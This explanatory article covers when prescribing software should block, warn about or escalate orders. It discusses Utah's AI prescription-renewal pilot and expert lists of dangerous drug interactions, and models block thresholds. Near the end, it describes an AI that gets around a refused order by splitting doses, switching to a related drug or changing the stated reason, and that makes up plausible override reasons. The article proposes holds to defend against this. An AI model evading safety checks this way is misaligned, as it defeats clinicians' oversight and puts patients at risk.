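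In the second phase, the AI's renewals for the next 1,000 patients would go straight to the pharmacy, and physicians would review all of them afterwards. Fierce Healthcare, however, reports that the company will sample only 10 per cent in that phase. In the third phase, physicians would routinely review only 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The agreement lists what the company must measure before moving on, such as agreement with physicians, but sets no thresholds for these measures.

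Before the second phase, the state could also test the AI on invented patients, as with the heart failure agents, and count how often it escalates people who feel well but have an overdue blood test or failing kidneys.

### The FDA's position

Utah can waive only its own laws, and the agreement leaves federal law in force. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Choosing not to enforce the law does not mean that the agency has tested the system or found it safe, and the agency could change its mind. The companies building heart failure agents, by contrast, are preparing to apply for FDA authorisation.

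Much ordinary decision support needs no authorisation, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with the kind of medical information found in a patient's record or a guideline. It must advise a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for the advice independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions and became more lenient towards software that gives a doctor a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

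A warning that displays a potassium of 5.9, the limit of 5.5 and the guideline that sets the limit fits the exemption well, because a doctor can check all three. A language model's advice fits less easily, because the model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. In the pilot's first phase, Doctronic could argue that its AI only advises the physician who approves the renewal. That argument would fail in the later phases, when the prescription reaches the pharmacy before any physician has seen it. The FDA would then have to regulate the system as a device or keep choosing not to enforce the law.

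## Choosing between a block, a warning and judgement

Anyone who sets up a system like Utah's has to decide which orders the software should block, which should trigger a warning and which it should let through. A simple calculation can compare the harm a block prevents with the harm it causes. But hospitals rarely know the exact numbers, so they also need tests that don't require them.

### When a block prevents more harm than it causes

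Suppose a rule flags a certain kind of order. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged order is harmful, *L* the harm if a harmful order goes ahead, and *c* the harm of blocking an order that was right. Allowing every flagged order costs *pL* per order on average, and blocking every one costs (1 − *p*)*c*. Blocking is better when

```
pL > (1 − p)c,    or, rearranged,    p > c / (L + c)
```

If blocking a safe order does 1 point of harm and allowing a harmful one does 99, the threshold for blocking is a 1 per cent probability that the order is harmful. A block is worth having even if 98 of every 100 orders it stops are safe. A low positive predictive value is therefore a weak argument against a hard stop when refusal does the patient almost no harm.

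The numbers below are invented, on a scale where a death counts as 1,000 points.

| Order | p | L | c | Threshold | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiluted potassium on a general ward | 99% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | Block |
| Warfarin with co-trimoxazole, another antibiotic would work | 5% | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | Block |
| Warfarin with co-trimoxazole, no other antibiotic works well | 5% | 100 | 60 | 37.5% | Allow |
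| Three months of spironolactone at 5.6, held two days for a new test | 2% | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1% | Block |
| Three months of spironolactone at 5.6, refused outright | 2% | 100 | 5 | 4.8% | Allow |

The answer for undiluted potassium hardly depends on the exact numbers. Even if only one injection in 100 were harmful, *p* would still be ten times the threshold.

Whether to block warfarin with co-trimoxazole depends on the infection. Suppose nine patients in ten could take another antibiotic and the tenth could not. The average *c* is then 6.9 and the threshold is 6.5 per cent, so a rule that can't distinguish between the patients should allow the combination for all of them. The loss is 5 points per patient if everyone is allowed the combination, about 6.6 if everyone is blocked, and about 1.4 if only the nine with an alternative are blocked. It is therefore well worth identifying the patients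 who have no alternative.

For spironolactone, the length of the refusal matters most, because a two-day hold does far less harm than three months without the drug.

The formula counts no harm from blocking a harmful order. But a block can still do some harm when a patient who would bleed on the combination also badly needs the antibiotic.

### Adding a warning or an escalation

A warning or an escalation is only as good as the ability of the person who answers it to separate harmful orders from safe ones. Let *a* be the cost in time and attention, *s* the share of harmful orders the person stops, and *w* the share of right orders the person stops by mistake. The average cost is

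```
a + (1 − s)pL + w(1 − p)c
```

For the mixed group of warfarin patients, invented values give these results:

| Response | a | s | w | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow every order | 0 | 0% | 0% | 5.0 |
| Block every order | 0 | 100% | 100% | 6.6 |
| Warning that doctors consider | 0.1 | 40% | 5% | 3.4 |
| Warning that doctors answer out of habit | 0.1 | 15% | 15% | 5.3 |
| Pharmacist reviews each order | 0.5 | 80% | 5% | 1.8 |

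A warning that doctors answer out of habit is worse than no warning, because they stop correct orders as often as harmful ones. This is plausible, because in the trial by Duke and colleagues, physicians who saw blood results followed warnings at about the same rate for high-risk patients as for others.

Pharmacist review does best here because the pharmacist can ask which infection the patient has. If treatment had to wait for the review and the delay raised *a* above about 2 points, the warning that doctors consider would be better.

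### What the calculation leaves out

The value of *p* is usually uncertain, and published figures can differ tenfold. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of interaction warnings in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, and judged 31.8 per cent of them inappropriate. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2 per cent of 38,409 warnings about "very severe" interactions, and pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2 per cent of the overrides they reviewed. With a threshold of 6.5 per cent, a *p* of 31.8 per cent would favour a block and a *p* of 3.2 per cent would favour allowing the order.

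Neither figure is really *p*, because a doctor can override a warning unwisely without harming anyone, and both figures leave out the orders that doctors changed in response to the warning. The Harvard sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, in a system that had already dropped many unimportant warnings. At the other hospital, one pair of blood thinners caused half the warnings. The software there also compared drugs over too long a period, so it could produce a warning even when a patient had stopped one drug before starting the other.

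A hospital can deal with this uncertainty by comparing the options at the lowest and highest plausible values of *p*. If the same option is better at both, as it is for undiluted potassium, the exact value doesn't matter. If the better option changes, escalation is usually safer than a block until someone has reviewed a few hundred flagged orders.

The formula also applies to one order at a time, but alert fatigue builds up over thousands. Suppose a hospital adds 10,000 minor warnings a year, and doctors then act on 35 per cent of the 200 most serious warnings instead of 40 per cent. Ten more harmful orders would go ahead. At 100 points each, they add 1,000 points, or 0.1 for each minor warning added, which is too small to notice when looking at a single warning.

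Finally, the formula counts all harm equally, whoever gets the blame. People will probably blame the doctor if a patient bleeds after the doctor dismissed a warning. They may blame the hospital if a block it wrote keeps a patient from getting an antibiotic, or the software company if a patient is harmed and there was no warning. A company that fears lawsuits therefore has a reason to warn about almost everything and block almost nothing. AHRQ PSNet's *High-priority drug–drug interactions for use in electronic health records* (2014) mentions worries about liability as one reason better interaction warnings were slow to arrive.

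### Tests that need no numbers

When the numbers are missing, five questions can guide the choice instead: can anyone list the exceptions, are the inputs reliable, is the harm fast and irreversible, is refusal itself safe, and can approval come in time?

A rule blocking daily methotrexate needs only a short list of exceptions, mainly for cancer treatment. Patients with arthritis take the drug once a week, and a daily dose can destroy their bone marrow. Exceptions are much harder to list for citalopram, an antidepressant that can disturb the heart's rhythm, when it is combined with other drugs that have the same effect. For this combination, Chou and colleagues used the drugs and doses plus eight facts about the patient, including sex, age, heart failure, sepsis and a potassium level below 3.5. Such a list is good for deciding who should get a warning but is a poor basis for a hard stop, because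 other facts about the patient may well matter too.

Inputs in the order itself, such as the drug, dose and route, are more reliable than laboratory results, recorded diagnoses and the reasons doctors enter for an order. Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013) note in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* that the companies selling interaction databases know which patient facts matter but don't control how each hospital records them. These databases also miss dangers that begin when a drug is stopped. For example, a patient taking clonidine and propranolol, two blood pressure drugs, can have a sharp rise in blood pressure after stopping clonidine, but no new order triggers a check.

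The speed of harm matters because slow harm, such as a rising INR, leaves time for a blood test, while an injection that stops the heart does not.

Whether refusing a treatment is safe depends mostly on the alternatives. One expert consulted by Phansalkar and colleagues argued that an interaction should count as more severe when the doctor has an easy alternative, because there is less reason to accept the risk. The conclusion is sensible, but keeping *c* separate from *L* is clearer, because otherwise "severe" could mean either that a combination is deadly or that it is easy to avoid. Sometimes the software doesn't need to refuse anything. For instance, calcium and iron reduce the absorption of quinolone antibiotics, and a rule that spaces the doses solves the problem.

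Having an approver available by phone does not ensure that approval comes in time. In Philadelphia, the pharmacists were available, but the doctors apparently never called them. The hospital also has to decide who contacts the approver, how soon the approver must answer, and what happens to the patient if nobody answers.

A hard stop suits an order if exceptions are few, the rule's inputs are reliable, and refusal is safe or quickly reversible. The case is stronger if the order could cause fast, irreversible harm, but that isn't enough by itself, because withholding an emergency drug can kill just as quickly.

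### Lists of dangerous drug pairs

Expert panels have tried to make these choices for all hospitals. In 2010 the US government's office for health information technology commissioned a list of interactions that every hospital system should warn about. Phansalkar and colleagues searched 20 years of research for ways to rank interactions and discussed the results with experts from universities, hospitals, database companies and regulators. They settled on five criteria: severity, probability, what the clinician would have to do, the patient's characteristics and the strength of the evidence. Severity corresponds roughly to *L* and probability to *p*. According to *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank*, the panel that drew up the list also considered whether the doctor had an alternative, which affects *c*.

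The final list has 15 interactions, mostly between classes of drugs. Six involve MAO inhibitors, an old type of antidepressant that doctors now seldom prescribe. The list omits warfarin with co-trimoxazole and all combinations that raise potassium. This doesn't mean those combinations are safe, because the panel intended a minimum set. Many patients need two potassium-raising drugs, so a universal warning about them would often be wrong.

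A list of classes also leaves room for disagreement about which drugs belong to each class. *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* counts 360 pairs of individual drugs in the list. Cornu, Phansalkar and colleagues (2018), in *High-priority and low-priority drug-drug interactions in different international Electronic Health Record systems*, counted 742 pairs.

Cornu and colleagues compared five hospital systems in four countries, using records mostly from 2009 to 2012. The two American systems, both in Boston, had warnings for all 15 drug interactions studied, the British and Korean systems each had them for 11, and the Belgian system had them for nine. Some warnings were missing for ordinary reasons, such as a drug not being licensed in Britain. One Boston system had hard stops for at least some drug pairs in 12 of the interactions, the other in 11, and the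 British system in five. The Belgian and Korean systems had none, and Cornu and colleagues suggest that the Belgian hospital was reluctant to use them.

Simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, can cause severe muscle damage when a patient also takes the antifungal ketoconazole. One Boston system moved this pair from a note on the screen to a dismissible warning and then to a hard stop within about three years. The Korean system gave a dismissible warning, and the British system did not include the pair.

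A second panel chose 33 drug interactions whose alerts should not interrupt the doctor. *Drug-drug interactions that should be non-interruptive in order to reduce alert fatigue* reports that these made up 36 per cent of the interactions displayed at one institution, so removing the pop-ups could spare doctors many interruptions. But the list includes all three pairings of ACE inhibitors, thiazide diuretics and anti-inflammatory painkillers. A patient on lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide and ibuprofen takes one drug from each class, and a system that applied the list and checked only pairs would not interrupt the doctor about the combination, despite the risk to the kidneys.

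The list also includes ACE inhibitors combined with drugs such as losartan. Doctors now generally avoid this combination because it can raise potassium and damage the kidneys. Cornu and colleagues recommend keeping low-priority warnings where doctors can look them up, rather than switching them off completely.

Drug databases also disagree about how serious an interaction is. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* compares a British, a French and an American source. All three rated 1,768 interactions as critical, only about a quarter of the interactions that appeared in all three. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, three databases rated 61, 22 and 16 per cent of the same 107 interactions as "major". Their advice differed less, with 23, 13 and 15 per cent of the combinations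 marked as ones to avoid or replace. A hospital that turned every "major" rating into a hard stop could therefore get nearly four times as many blocks from one supplier as from another. The advice to avoid a combination is a better starting point for hard stops because it varies less between databases.

### High-alert medicines and never events

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices publishes lists of high-alert medicines, which are especially likely to cause serious injury when used in error. It bases the lists on error reports, surveys of practitioners and expert advice. The hospital list includes insulin, opioids, blood thinners and concentrated potassium chloride. These drugs have a high *L*, but most orders for them are right, and blocking a patient's insulin can be fatal. The list can help identify dangerous actions, such as a tenfold overdose, but it doesn't justify blocking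 the drugs themselves.

England's National Health Service defines never events as serious incidents that should not happen if hospitals use the strong barriers already available. The five groups of never events that involve medicines do not include drug interactions. They are mistaken use of strong potassium, drugs given by the wrong route, certain insulin overdoses, methotrexate overdoses outside cancer treatment, and mistaken use of high-strength midazolam, a sedative.

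In NHS England's *Appendix* to a consultation on the policy, focus groups rated the barrier meant to prevent each event. They put the barrier for strong potassium in the top category, elimination, because most wards no longer stock it. For midazolam, hospitals keep only one strength in most areas. For methotrexate, prescribing software should prevent a daily order. But only about half of the hospital trusts with electronic systems had set this up properly, around 40 per cent had done so partly, and about 10 per cent had no protection, so the strength of this barrier depends on the hospital.

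The focus groups found that many surgical events had weaker barriers, which depend on tired people following a checklist. England's care regulator had raised similar doubts in 2018, according to NHS England's *Never Events policy and framework*. NHS England's *Never Events framework consultation 2024* reports that the service began exploring a new approach in September 2025, after the consultation. Provisional figures from NHS England list 403 never events, of which two involved high-strength midazolam and one a methotrexate overdose. The low numbers for these two drugs suggest that the barriers against such errors work, although staff may not report every incident.

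The three methods give different results partly because they have different purposes. The American interaction panel asked which drug combinations should trigger a warning everywhere, the high-alert list covers drugs whose misuse does the most damage, and the NHS list covers incidents that hospitals know how to prevent. Strong potassium is on the high-alert and NHS lists, but it can't be on a list of interactions because it is dangerous alone. Warfarin is a high-alert medicine, but its combination with co-trimoxazole is on neither the interaction list nor the NHS list.

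### When an AI places the order

Alert fatigue does not affect an AI, so a hospital can check every order the AI proposes against hundreds of rules. But soft stops, which are warnings the prescriber can override by giving a reason, lose most of their value. A doctor who overrides one may have information about the patient that isn't in the software, whereas an AI can produce a plausible reason in a second, whether or not it has new information. Most soft stops for an AI should therefore become escalations to a clinician.

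Escalation moves the fatigue to the clinicians who review the cases. If an AI handles 2,000 renewals a day and escalates 10 per cent of them, clinicians get 200 cases, which take ten hours to review at three minutes each. If most of the cases are trivial, clinicians will start approving them without reading them, and the escalations will protect patients no better than the warnings they replaced.

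An AI can also repeat a mistake across many more patients than a doctor can. A doctor who misunderstands the potassium limit endangers only their own patients until a colleague notices. Suppose 1 per cent of the AI's 2,000 daily renewals are for spironolactone in patients with dangerously high potassium, and it misses the danger every time. It would renew the drug for 20 such patients a day, or 600 in a month. Each patient is harmed no more than by a doctor's mistake, but a hard stop is worth more for the AI because it prevents the same error hundreds of times. The hospital should also measure *p* again for the AI, because its mistakes may differ from those of doctors.

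An AI may also resubmit a refused order in another form. If a rule blocks 50 mg of spironolactone, the AI could place two orders for 25 mg, switch to eplerenone, or change the stated reason to one that the rule accepts. This could happen without any intent to cheat, because a program that keeps trying to complete its task after an error message could find a version that passes. Clinicians also look for workarounds, but they have less time to try them.

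The check should therefore add up doses across orders and treat closely related drugs as one group. It should also remember what it has refused:

```
WHEN a rule refuses an order placed by an AI:
    CALL a clinician and show the original order
    HOLD further orders from the AI for this patient and drug group
    ALLOW the AI to cancel or reduce existing doses of that group,
        but not to restart them
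    keep the hold until a clinician answers
```

The hold needs a deadline, as any escalation does. Letting the AI reduce a dose is reasonable for spironolactone, but a hospital should not allow this for drugs that are dangerous to reduce suddenly, such as clonidine.

### Sorting some orders

The table applies the tests to 11 orders. Entries marked "warn" are for orders placed by a clinician. The same order from an AI should usually go to a clinician.

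| Order | Response | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Undiluted potassium chloride on a general ward | Block | Almost nobody benefits, and premixed bags are available |
| One dose of co-trimoxazole with more than 1,000 mg of trimethoprim | Block | No standard treatment needs it, and the order contains all the facts |
| Daily methotrexate for arthritis | Block | The correct schedule is weekly, and the patient can safely wait for a corrected order |
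| Spironolactone with potassium above 6.0 | Block until a clinician lifts it | A short pause does little harm, while high potassium can kill within hours |
| Warfarin with co-trimoxazole | Escalate; usually allow both for a day | Some patients need both, and there is time for an INR test |
| An AI's request to raise spironolactone at 5.3 | Escalate | The current dose continues, and cardiologists may disagree |
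| Repeat of full-dose spironolactone at 5.6 | Warn, propose half the dose and order a test | Stopping a useful drug can also do harm |
| Ibuprofen for a patient on lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide | Warn and suggest another painkiller | The danger depends on the patient's kidneys and fluid levels |
| An antibiotic listed among the patient's allergies | Warn | Reactions can be fast, but many recorded allergies are wrong |
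| Restarting a statin in a frail 80-year-old | Leave to judgement | It depends on her wishes and how long she is likely to live |
| The balance of fluids and vasopressors in sepsis | Leave to judgement, within outer dose limits | Experts disagree, and withholding treatment can kill |

Some of these choices depend on the hospital. If no pharmacist works at night, orders for warfarin with co-trimoxazole have to be escalated to a senior doctor, or should trigger a warning instead until morning.

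The choice is most debatable for allergies. Bell and colleagues found better prescribing in all four studies that isolated the effect of allergy warnings, which suggests that doctors take at least some of them seriously. A vague entry such as "rash as a child" justifies a warning at most. But if the record describes a reaction that stopped the patient's breathing, and another antibiotic would work, the system should block the order and let only a specialist lift the block.
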